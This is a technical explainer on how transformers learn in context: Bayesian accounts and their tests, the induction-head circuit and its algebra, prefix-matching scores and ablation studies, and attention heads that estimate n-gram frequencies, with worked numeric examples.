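More complicated sources with a fixed number of unknowns have the same problem. If a source has $k$ hidden states, adjacent passages can share at most $\ln k$ nats of information, however long they are. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) notes that for sources with a fixed number of continuous parameters, the shared information grows only with the logarithm of the passage length. This corresponds to an excess loss that falls like $1/n$. Under Hilberg's hypothesis with $\gamma$ near 0.3, the excess falls much more slowly and the shared information grows like $n^{0.7}$. If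 that holds over long distances, a text must keep introducing new information that helps predict later text.

Dębowski suggests that these new things are facts. He proved a formal version of the claim that if a text of length $n$ repetitively describes $n^b$ independent facts, with $b$ between 0 and 1, then adjacent passages of that length share more than $n^b$ of information. The vet's surname is such a fact, because general knowledge of English could not supply "Farrow" and the document uses it again. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline at long context to remaining uncertainty about the text's underlying grammar, and its prediction agrees with the losses measured there. The two explanations are compatible, since both require a document to have far more hidden properties than its opening can reveal.

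### Evidence from learning curves

Xie and colleagues tested their theory on GINC, an artificial dataset in which each document has a hidden concept. After training on GINC, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned from examples in the prompt. This ability depended on the hidden concepts.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' theorem to predict the whole learning curve. Their formula for the probability of the correct next example after $n$ examples of a task is

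$$p_n = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{Kn+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{Kn}}$$

where $\rho_m$ is the prior probability of task $m$, $P_m$ is the probability of the example under that task, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. With $K = 1$ and the two sources above, a run of x's gives 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765, as in the worked example.

They fitted this formula and three alternatives to GPT-2-style models trained on GINC. On the full curves, all four fitted about equally well, though the Bayesian formula was very slightly the worst. When they used only the first 5 percent of each curve to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula was the most accurate, with a relative error of 4.9 percent against 6.2 percent for an ordinary power law. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which matches how the researchers built the dataset.

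The formula also fit large models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fits suggested that safety training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior without making the model slower to learn it from examples. Still, curves with such similar shapes are weak evidence that a network follows Bayes' theorem internally.

### Where real models depart from Bayes' theorem

Some data, such as coin flips, have no meaningful order. A Bayesian predictor that treats the flips as independent flips of one coin must give the same prediction whatever order they came in. Its prediction for the next observation must also equal its average prediction for a later one, taken over the possible observations in between and weighted by the probabilities it gives them. This is called the martingale property. In the two-source example, the probability of x after a single x is 0.68. To predict the token after next, the predictor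 averages over the next token, which is x with probability 0.68, raising the prediction to 0.765, or y with probability 0.32, lowering it to 0.5. The average is still 0.68, because the predictor hasn't seen the next token and so has no new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 coin flips and had it generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models satisfied the property, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips, and were clear on numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

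Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction but ask how much the violations increase the model's loss. A model's expected extra loss compared with the Bayesian predictor is the divergence between their predictions, so it can be small even if the order of the examples affects the model's predictions somewhat. After 256 observations, the extra loss of two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction on two-valued data and 0.022 to 0.039 bits (at most about 0.027 nats) on four-valued data.

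With that many observations, Bayesian updating and copying the observed frequencies give almost the same answer, so the data can't distinguish them. Short sequences are more informative. After four observations of four-valued data, raw frequencies give no probability to any value that hasn't appeared. The models gave unseen values some probability, and their predictions, averaged over different orderings, were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies.

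Chlon and colleagues trace the effect of order to position encodings. They trained small transformers on random binary sequences and found that order made no difference without a position encoding. All four encodings they tried introduced some sensitivity to order. Predicting ordinary text requires this sensitivity, since rearranging the sentences of a story changes what should come next. The objection therefore applies more to lists of interchangeable examples than to the prose on which researchers measure the token-loss difference.

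In other experiments, most of the error came from the models' priors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested began with a bias towards heads, then updated in a broadly Bayesian way. When the coin's bias changed halfway through a sequence of 100 flips, a Bayesian rule that gradually discounts older flips matched the models' predictions better than one that weights all flips equally. Discounting can be reasonable, because old evidence should count for less if the source may have changed.

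*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger errors. The study gave seven open models one coin flip per turn of a conversation. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of small models often moved too little and those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In a second test, larger models were better at inferring a user's type from film ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of how the user would rate a film that was not among those shown. Both this study and Chlon and colleagues' tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so differences in how they presented the data probably explain part of the disagreement.

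Even a perfect match with Bayes' theorem wouldn't show how a transformer computes its predictions, because many procedures can produce the same probabilities. In the two-source example, a predictor only needs to know how many more x's than y's have appeared. Chlon and colleagues could read such counts from the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B. When they took the part of the activations that carried the counts in one prompt and patched it into a prompt with different counts, this restored 85 to 88 percent of the difference in the model's output. The model therefore uses the counts, but the experiment doesn't identify the attention heads that collect them. Counting tokens also wouldn't be enough to complete "Dr Ismene", which requires finding the one earlier place where the surname appeared.

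## The induction circuit, step by step

To predict what follows the second "Dr Ismene", a model needs to find the token that followed "Ismene" the first time. Elhage and colleagues analysed the weights of a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, and worked out how it does this. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. An induction head in the second layer uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

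### One repeated name, two layers

For simplicity, this example treats each word of the vet passage as one token. The passage begins "The village's new vet was Dr Ismene Farrow", so "Ismene" is at position 7 and "Farrow" at position 8. At position 8, the previous-token head attends to position 7, whatever token is there. It adds a transformed copy of the "Ismene" embedding to the residual stream at position 8. The residual stream there now encodes both that the current token is "Farrow" and that the previous token was "Ismene".

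The copy has to be transformed so that later layers can distinguish "preceded by Ismene" from "is Ismene". *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this as a remapping, in which each token $a$ has one vector for its own embedding and another for its role as the previous token.

The previous-token head does the same at every position. It marks "Dr" as following "was" and "Farrow" as following "Ismene" before it's clear which words will recur, and most of these marks are never used.

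Two sentences later, "Ismene" appears again. The induction head computes a query from this current token. The query matches the key at position 8, which contains the "preceded by Ismene" mark. The head therefore puts most of its attention on "Farrow", copies that token's identity to the current position and raises the logit of "Farrow".

If the current token has not appeared before, no key matches. Attention weights must still add up to 1, so the induction head attends to the first token of the text, whose value vector is small and has little effect. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small that follows this pattern when a random sequence occurs twice. During the first pass, the head attends mostly to the opening token. During the second, it attends mostly to the token that followed the current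 token in the first pass.

### The algebra of matching and copying

With a head's query written as $q_t = W_Q h_t$ and its key as $k_s = W_K h_s$, their dot product is

$$q_t \cdot k_s = h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

When the head attends to position $s$, it adds $W_{OV} h_s$, scaled by the attention weight, to the stream at position $t$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. So $W_{QK}$ does the matching and $W_{OV}$ does the copying.

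Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of token $x$. Leaving out all other components, the stream at position $s$ after the previous-token head has acted is

$$h_s = e(x_s) + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(x_{s-1})$$

The induction head builds its key from this sum. With only the current token on the query side, the score becomes

$$q_t \cdot k_s = e(x_t)^\top W_{QK}\, e(x_s) \;+\; e(x_t)^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(x_{s-1})$$

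The term with $e(x_s)$ compares the current token with the token at position $s$, while the term with $e(x_{s-1})$ compares it with the token before position $s$. Induction depends on the second term. If the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ gives a high score whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key.

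For copying, the relevant quantity is the effect on the logits of attending fully to position $s$:

$$\Delta z = W_U W_{OV}\, e(x_s)$$

Here $W_U$ is the network's last linear map. The head copies if the largest entry of $\Delta z$ is usually the one for $x_s$. Neither condition depends on a particular token, so the same weights can complete both "Dr Ismene Farrow" and a string of nonsense.

Elhage and colleagues checked both conditions using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of the copying matrix means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and a positive eigenvalue of the matching matrix means that some combination of tokens matches itself. All the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it attends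 to. They later found that a software bug had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small model was more complicated than the two-head account.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer, each position's stream contains only its own token and perhaps its position number. The score between the second "Ismene" and "Farrow" is $e(\text{Ismene})^\top W_{QK}\, e(\text{Farrow})$, plus any effect of position. This score would be the same if the earlier text had said "Dr Patricia Farrow". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the two positions as initially sharing no information. A first-layer head can easily match the second "Ismene" with the first, but it can only copy "Ismene" from there.

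One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in such a model attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and raise their probability. After the fragment "R", for example, a head may attend to an earlier "Ralph" and promote "alph". This works only for combinations the model learned in training. It also causes errors, because where the head attends doesn't depend on the token it will promote. If one head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

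The obstacle for one-layer models is that a key contains nothing about the preceding token. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models also learned to predict much better late in their context.

### A second route through position numbers

The information can also travel through the query, which researchers call Q-composition. Ji-An and colleagues describe how this works. An earlier head, called a duplicate-token head, attends from the second "Ismene" to the first and copies the first one's position number, 7, instead of the token. The induction head builds its query from this number, shifted by one, so it attends to position 8, where it finds "Farrow".

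Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position number to the token embedding. Their own models didn't put position numbers into the residual stream, so no head could copy them. Rotary encoding also prevents this copying, because it adds position information only when a head compares queries with keys. *Induction heads*, an illustrated explainer, notes that transformers seem able to reconstruct position numbers on their own, which would make the mechanism possible in principle, but its author knew of no model that uses them this way.

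The key route can dominate even in GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small chooses the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. It used path patching, which changes only the information passing from one chosen component to another. Two previous-token heads, in layers 2 and 4, affected the induction heads' keys at the position after the first occurrence of the repeated name, but had no significant effect through the queries. The result covers only one kind of sentence, so GPT-2 may still use position numbers elsewhere.

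Some models need both routes at once. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the position being predicted has no visible token to build a query from. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that a first-layer head attending to a neighbouring token helps build both the query at the hidden position and the key at the source. Across six such models, this combination contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the induction heads' attention scores, while every other combination contributed less than 2.4.

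### How closely real heads follow the account

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tested the two-head account by replacing the heads' attention with idealised versions. Adam Scherlis described the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The team used two-layer transformers without MLPs, often with one head of each kind. They measured how much the loss rose when they ablated a head, then how much of that rise the idealised version undid.

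Attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99 percent of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to whatever followed the current token before, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 percent. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percent. Even in a very small model, about a quarter of the induction head's effect came from attention that neither rule describes. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

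Larger models still seem to depend on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine of them from each of three models and measured how often the model's top prediction correctly continued an artificial repeated pattern. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05 percent to zero, while removing a matched set of random heads left it at 4.40 percent. In OLMo 1B, it fell from 1 percent to zero, while removing random heads raised it. The result for OLMoE is less clear. Removing its previous-token heads cut accuracy from 4.8 to 0.3 percent, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.3 percent. Because accuracy was so low even with all heads in place, the test can show that the previous-token heads are necessary for the few successes, but it reveals little about how the models handle ordinary repetition.

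### The prefix-matching score

Reading weights is impractical in a large model, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. They take $N$ random tokens, repeat the sequence once, and measure how much attention a head pays to the token that induction would predict:

$$S = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{t,\; t-N+1}$$

$A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$. With $N = 5$, the sequence might be A B C D E A B C D E. For the second B, at position 7, the formula uses the attention weight from that position to position $7 - 5 + 1 = 3$, the first C. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the correct token.

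To test for induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once, and counts any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. That threshold is far above chance, since a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score only about 0.005 on those sequences.

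Olsson and colleagues chose random token sequences to exclude heads that attend to plausible next tokens without using the earlier pairing. In the vet passage, for example, a head might attend to "Farrow" because surnames often follow first names. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible continuation than another until the sequence repeats.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also required induction heads to copy, and scored this separately on a scale from −1 to 1. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that promote induction heads, and found that using the prefix-matching score alone gave worse results than a measure that also covered copying.

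### What copying gains and what it costs

Suppose that without the induction head a model gives token B a probability of $p = 0.01$, and that the head adds $a = 4$ to B's logit. The softmax turns this into

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{a}}{1 - p + p\,e^{a}} = \frac{0.01 \times 54.6}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 54.6} \approx 0.36$$

If B comes next, the loss falls from 4.61 nats to 1.03, a reduction of 3.57. If another token comes next, the loss rises by $\ln 1.536 \approx 0.43$ nats, because that token's probability has been divided by the same denominator, 1.536.

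If B follows with probability $r$, the average change in loss is

$$\Delta L = \ln(1 - p + p\,e^{a}) - r\,a$$

With these numbers it is $0.43 - 4r$, which is negative when $r$ is above about 0.11. Copying therefore lowers the average loss when B follows more than about 11 percent of the time. It can help even when most guesses are wrong, because a correct guess lowers the loss by more than eight times as much as a wrong one raises it.

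The threshold depends on B's probability before the boost. If B starts at 0.5, the same boost raises it to 0.98, which lowers the loss by only 0.68 nats when B follows but raises it by 3.33 nats when it doesn't. Copying then reduces the average loss only if B follows more than 83 percent of the time. For any $r$, the average loss is lowest when the boost raises B's probability to exactly $r$. An increase of 4 is ideal for a token that starts at 0.01 and follows about 36 percent of the time.

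In the *Harry Potter* paragraph that Olsson and colleagues examined, prediction improved at the end of "The Dursleys" but got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where copying raised the probability of "D", the beginning of "Dursley". Matching on a longer stretch of text would not necessarily have helped, because both this sentence and the earlier "Mrs Dursley was thin and blonde" begin with "Mrs" after a full stop.

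The word "Mrs" occurs five times in that paragraph, and "Dursley" follows three of the last four. If every case had the illustrative starting probability of 0.01, a boost of 4 would reduce the loss by $3 \times 3.57$ nats on those three and raise it by 0.43 nats on the other. The total loss can therefore fall a lot despite a single confident mistake. Still, Olsson and colleagues compared the model before and after a period of training in which other things may have changed too, so the two tokens illustrate copying but don't measure how much the induction heads contributed.

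### Why later tokens have more to match

An induction head can help only if the current token, or something similar, has appeared before. At position $t$ there are $t-1$ earlier tokens. If a certain token makes up a share $f$ of the text and its occurrences are independent, the probability that it has already appeared is

$$1 - (1-f)^{t-1}$$

If a token makes up 0.2 percent of a text and its occurrences are independent, the chance that it has already appeared is about 9 percent at position 50 and 63 percent at position 500. Real occurrences aren't independent, since a character's name may appear often in one chapter and not at all in the next, but the chance of finding an earlier occurrence still can't fall as the context grows.

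A circuit with fixed weights can produce a loss that falls with position because matches become more frequent later in the context. If each match lowers the loss by the same amount on average wherever it occurs, more frequent matches lower the average loss more at late tokens. Olsson and colleagues compare induction heads to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts a new case from the most similar earlier ones and improves as it gets more of them. In their models, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50 before induction heads formed, but kept falling past that point once they had.

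A longer context also divides attention among more positions. Suppose the matching position scores 5 higher than all the others. With 50 positions it receives 75 percent of the attention ($e^5/(e^5 + 49)$), but with 500 positions it receives only 23 percent. If the match scores 10 higher, it still receives 98 percent at 500 positions. An induction head therefore has to score matches much higher than other positions to be useful late in a text.

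### A free-recall test of larger models

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (April 2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues borrowed a method from memory research. In free-recall experiments, people study a list of words and repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall its neighbours in the list, most often the word that came next. Bajaj and colleagues gave language models 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word in the middle of the list. They measured the probability the models assigned to each of the other words as the next token, and averaged over 5,000 random orders so that associations such as "blue" and "sky" would even out.

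The tests covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-trained version. Both versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word earlier. The instruction-trained Mistral did too, but its base version favoured repeating the same word. Llama 3.1 showed only a slight preference for the following word.

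Next, Bajaj and colleagues ablated the 100 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, separately, 100 random heads from outside the top 300. For the base models, the probability of the word that had followed was:

| Base model | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
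| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Removing induction heads weakened the preference in the models that had one, while removing random heads usually strengthened it. In base Gemma, however, removing 100 heads of either kind nearly eliminated the preference. The difference there is clearer with 30 heads, where removing induction heads left 0.2 percent and removing random heads left 2.2 percent. Most heads within a model had similar prefix-matching scores, so some of the 100 "induction heads" may differ little from heads further down the ranking.

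Most of these probabilities are tiny. One repeated word in a list of 500 is weak evidence that the list is about to start again, so a large boost would usually be a mistake. A second experiment provided stronger evidence for copying. The prompt contained lists of 14 random letters, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a new list for the model to reproduce. The instruction-trained Llama now predicted the correct next letter with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads left it at 0.90.

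The results were less consistent in other conditions. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads, and Mistral and Gemma didn't learn the task reliably enough to test. But the instruction-trained Llama, which had barely favoured the next word in the long random list, depended heavily on these heads once its prompt had shown that lists repeat.

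## How attention heads estimate frequencies from the context

"Ismene" has only one continuation in the vet passage, so copying that continuation works well, but many words have several. In a newspaper article, "minister" might follow "the" four times, "budget" twice and "opposition" once. A head that attends only to the latest match will promote whichever of these nouns came last.

Suppose, with the same odds as in the earlier two-source example, that one token follows A 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and that the model doesn't know which is more common. A model that uses one match has an expected loss of 0.627 nats however long the text is, while the expected loss of a model that counts all the matches approaches 0.500 nats as the text gets longer.

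An attention head can do this counting with the machinery it already has. If $N$ earlier positions match equally well and all others score far lower, the softmax gives each match a weight of about $1/N$. Suppose A has occurred three times, with B after it twice and C once. The head's weighted average of value vectors is then

$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, v_s \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\, v_B + \tfrac{1}{3}\, v_C$$

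The coefficients are the frequencies with which B and C have followed A.

### Markov chains as a test bed

Nobody knows the best possible prediction for ordinary text, so it is hard to judge how well a model estimates frequencies. Researchers instead use Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token (or, in a chain of order $k$, on the last $k$ tokens). A table of these probabilities defines the chain, with one row for each possible current token or sequence of $k$ tokens. The experimenter draws a new table for every sequence, so the model can't store it in its weights and has to estimate it from the context.

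If every possible row is equally likely in advance, Bayesian updating gives a simple formula for the best prediction. With $V$ symbols, the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + V}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far and $N_i$ is how often anything has. The added 1 keeps a successor possible even if it hasn't appeared yet.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on chains of two or three symbols. The models passed through three stages, illustrated here with the sequence A B B A B C C A C B A. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, here one third. Then they predicted from how often each symbol had occurred, ignoring the order. A and B occur four times each and C three times, which gives probabilities of about 0.36, 0.36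 and 0.27. After a long plateau the loss dropped suddenly, and the models began to predict from how often each symbol had followed the current one. The sequence ends in A, which B has followed twice and C once. Adding one to each count gives B a probability of 0.50, C 0.33 and A 0.17.

By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call the second-layer heads statistical induction heads. One-layer models never reached this last stage. On chains of order 2, models with three heads per layer reached a further stage, in which they counted what had followed each pair of tokens. Models with one head per layer did no better than counting what had followed the current token alone.

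The middle stage seems to have delayed the final one. Models trained on chains in which single-symbol counts carry no information learned to count pairs much faster and without the long plateau.

The model's final softmax takes logarithms of probabilities as input, so a head's frequency estimates still need to be converted. With two symbols, frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3 used directly as logits would become probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42. Edelman and colleagues note that rescaling the frequencies with a straight-line approximation to the logarithm can bring the loss close to the optimum. A model with MLP layers could learn a better conversion.

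### Matching on several tokens

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder problem. Its benchmark, RegBench, uses artificial languages, each generated by a random finite automaton. An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a symbol, and following the arrows produces a string. Each language had up to 18 symbols, and each state had up to four outgoing arrows. A model saw 10 to 20 strings from one language in sequence and had to predict each next symbol. The test languages did not appear in training.

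Transformers learned this with much less training data than the recurrent and convolutional models of the time. In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they could bring information about the two preceding tokens to each position. The head in layer 5 then attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the two most recent tokens. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, because an n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. The head did not seem to attend specifically to positions where the automaton had been in the same state, as it might if the model were inferring the automaton itself.

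The models' predictions also resembled those made by counting. The researchers compared predictions using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that don't overlap. Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.36 from the true probabilities, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the automaton, and 0.21 from a smoothed count of what had followed the last two tokens. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small MLP that received only such frequencies and learned how to combine them. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to counts based on one preceding token.

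In 2026, Kapl and colleagues used RegBench to test a looped transformer and a model that had grown during training by duplicating its layers. Both predicted unseen languages better than an ordinary transformer that applied the same number of layers, and the advantage appeared after about 15 symbols of the first string. However, the looped model's residual stream was twice as wide, so looping may not be the only cause of its advantage.

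### Exact matches, partial matches and pseudo-counts

Longer contexts are more informative but recur less often. An order-2 chain with five symbols has 25 contexts, so after 64 tokens each has occurred only two or three times on average. Raw counting gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet followed the current context, so the loss is infinite if that symbol comes next. Classical n-gram language models dealt with this by smoothing, which moves some probability to unseen successors and uses counts from shorter contexts.

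In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues show that an induction circuit can smooth its counts too. They constructed a two-layer transformer for chains of order $k$. Its first layer has $k$ heads, which copy the tokens one place back, two places back and so on. The single head in the second layer compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position. Agreement at place $r$ adds $\beta_r$ to that position's attention score. The circuit's probability for symbol $m$ is

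$$\hat p(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

$M$ is a set of places at which two contexts agree, and $\beta_M$ is the sum of $\beta_r$ over those places. $N_M$ is the number of earlier positions whose contexts agree with the current one at exactly those places, and $N_M(m)$ is the number of those positions that hold the symbol $m$. The exponentials come from the softmax.

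Exact matches, which agree at all $k$ places, have the largest weight, and partial matches have exponentially less. With $k = 2$ and each $\beta_r = \ln 10$, a position has weight 100 if both tokens agree, 10 if one does and 1 if neither does. The agreeing tokens needn't be the most recent ones, whereas in a classical n-gram model they must be. If the current context has never occurred, there are no exact matches and the prediction falls back on partial ones. As the $\beta_r$ grow without limit, the circuit approaches counting only exact matches, if there are any.

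The remaining term, $e^\kappa$, is present only when there is a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before every text. In the construction, this token's attention score is $\kappa$ whatever the context, and its value vector represents all symbols equally. The token therefore adds a pseudo-count of $e^\kappa/V$ for every symbol, as if each had appeared that many times before the text began.

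D'Angelo and colleagues then trained transformers on order-2 chains with five symbols to see whether they would learn the same thing. When the researchers drew every row of the table independently, models without the marker spread their attention over partial matches. Partial matches give no information about the current row, but they do put some probability on unseen symbols. Models with the marker attended to exact matches and to the marker. Both kinds of model came close to the best possible prediction, while raw counting did badly on short sequences.

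In a second set of chains, contexts that shared their most recent token had similar rows, so partial matches were useful for predicting the next token. The trained models used partial matches even with the marker present, and gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the one before it. These models beat every fixed pseudo-count the researchers tried. The constructed circuit, with only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ left to learn, did as well as the fully trained models. A standard transformer with an MLP showed the same attention pattern.

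### A worked example

For an order-1 chain, an earlier position either matches or doesn't. A match gets a weight of 10 here, any other position gets 1, and the total pseudo-count is 3. The earlier example, A B B A B C C A C B A, has ten transitions. Three start from A, the last token, so they count as matches, and they lead to B, B and C. The other seven lead to A three times and to B and C twice each.

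| Contribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three matches, weight 10 each | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Seven other positions, weight 1 each | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Beginning-of-sequence token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 23 | 13 | 40 |
| Prediction | 0.100 | 0.575 | 0.325 | 1 |
| Raw counting | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |

Smoothing raises the loss only slightly when the next token has already followed the current token in the context. The loss rises from 0.41 to 0.55 nats if the next token is B, and from 1.10 to 1.12 nats if it is C. If the next token is A, which has not yet followed the current token, smoothing reduces the loss from infinity to 2.30 nats.

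The prediction is also a mixture of three simpler ones. A match's weight of 10 can be split into 1, which any position gets, and 9 extra for being a match. So 67.5 percent of the prediction (27 of 40) comes from what has followed A, 25 percent from what has followed any symbol, and 7.5 percent from a uniform guess.

If the sequence were ten times longer with the same proportions, the marker's share of attention would fall from 7.5 to 0.8 percent. The positions that don't match would keep a share of about 18 percent, because their number would grow as fast as the number of matches. So with a fixed match weight, the prediction would stay biased towards overall frequencies. D'Angelo and colleagues give an approximate formula for choosing $\beta$ without the marker, and the value it gives accordingly rises with the length of the sequence.

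### How the error shrinks as counts grow

Suppose a predictor has seen $N$ successors of the current token and uses their frequencies $\hat p_i$ in place of the true probabilities $p_i$. When the errors are small, its extra loss is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\hat p_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

The average squared error of a frequency is $p_i(1-p_i)/N$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (1 - p_i) = \frac{V-1}{2N}$$

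This is also close to the best any method can guarantee. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, cite a proof that no estimator has a lower worst-case average loss once $N$ is large, and that a carefully smoothed count achieves it. Adding 1 to every count, as in the formula for Markov chains, at most doubles this loss. Raw counting guarantees no limit on the loss, because one unseen successor can make it infinite.

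With five symbols, the extra loss is about 0.2 nats after 10 observations of the current token and 0.02 nats after 100. To turn this into a loss-by-position curve, let $\pi_i$ be the share of the sequence that symbol $i$ makes up. By position $t$ it has occurred about $\pi_i t$ times, and it is the current token with probability $\pi_i$. The average extra loss is

$$\sum_i \pi_i\, \frac{V-1}{2\pi_i t} = \frac{V(V-1)}{2t}$$

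Rare symbols have worse estimates, but they are the current token less often, and the two effects cancel in the average loss. With five symbols, estimation error adds about 0.20 nats to the loss at token 50 and 0.02 at token 500. Loss would therefore fall by about 0.18 nats between those positions, entirely because a head with fixed weights averages over more matches.

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained small two-layer transformers to forecast one physical system from a series of measurements converted to tokens, then tested them on a different system. Across 500 such pairs of systems, the error in the long-run distribution implied by each model's forecasts fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the context, as it should for a model that counts transitions.

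On natural text the loss falls much more slowly than $1/t$, probably because documents keep introducing new names and phrases. The count for each starts at zero, so the slow overall decline may combine many fast declines that begin at different points in the document.

### How far this applies to natural language

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so no text is long enough to estimate a whole row by counting. But the extra loss depends on how many successors are possible. If only four tokens can follow "San" in an article, ten observations reduce the extra loss to about $3/20 = 0.15$ nats. The context alone doesn't show in advance which four they are, so the model must have learned in training what usually follows "San".

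Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers combine counts with knowledge from training in this way. Some of their chains had 64 symbols, and in one family all the rows favoured the same symbols, but the model had to infer which ones. After 64 tokens, when a symbol appeared for the first time and so had no earlier match, the transformer still predicted its successor about 0.55 nats better than a uniform guess. In another family the rows shared no such preference, and the transformer's prediction after a new symbol was almost uniform, as it should be.

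They also measured how much token order helped prediction by comparing a normally trained model with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn only overall frequencies. Where the previous token carried no information about the next one, using the order slightly increased the loss. Where it was highly informative, the gain after 64 tokens was 0.18 nats, the same as for the best possible predictor. The largest of these models had 26 million parameters, and all the data were artificial.

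The most direct evidence that counting helps with real text comes from Akyürek and colleagues, who built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and trained the models on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. These heads attended equally to every position that followed a match of the last one, two or three tokens. Adding them to a transformer reduced perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82, or about 0.07 nats per token. In another type of model, heads that matched only one token reduced perplexity from 15.65 to 15.54, and the full set reduced it to 15.24, so most of that gain needed the longer matches. The models without these heads had evidently not learned to do all this themselves, though larger ones with more training might.

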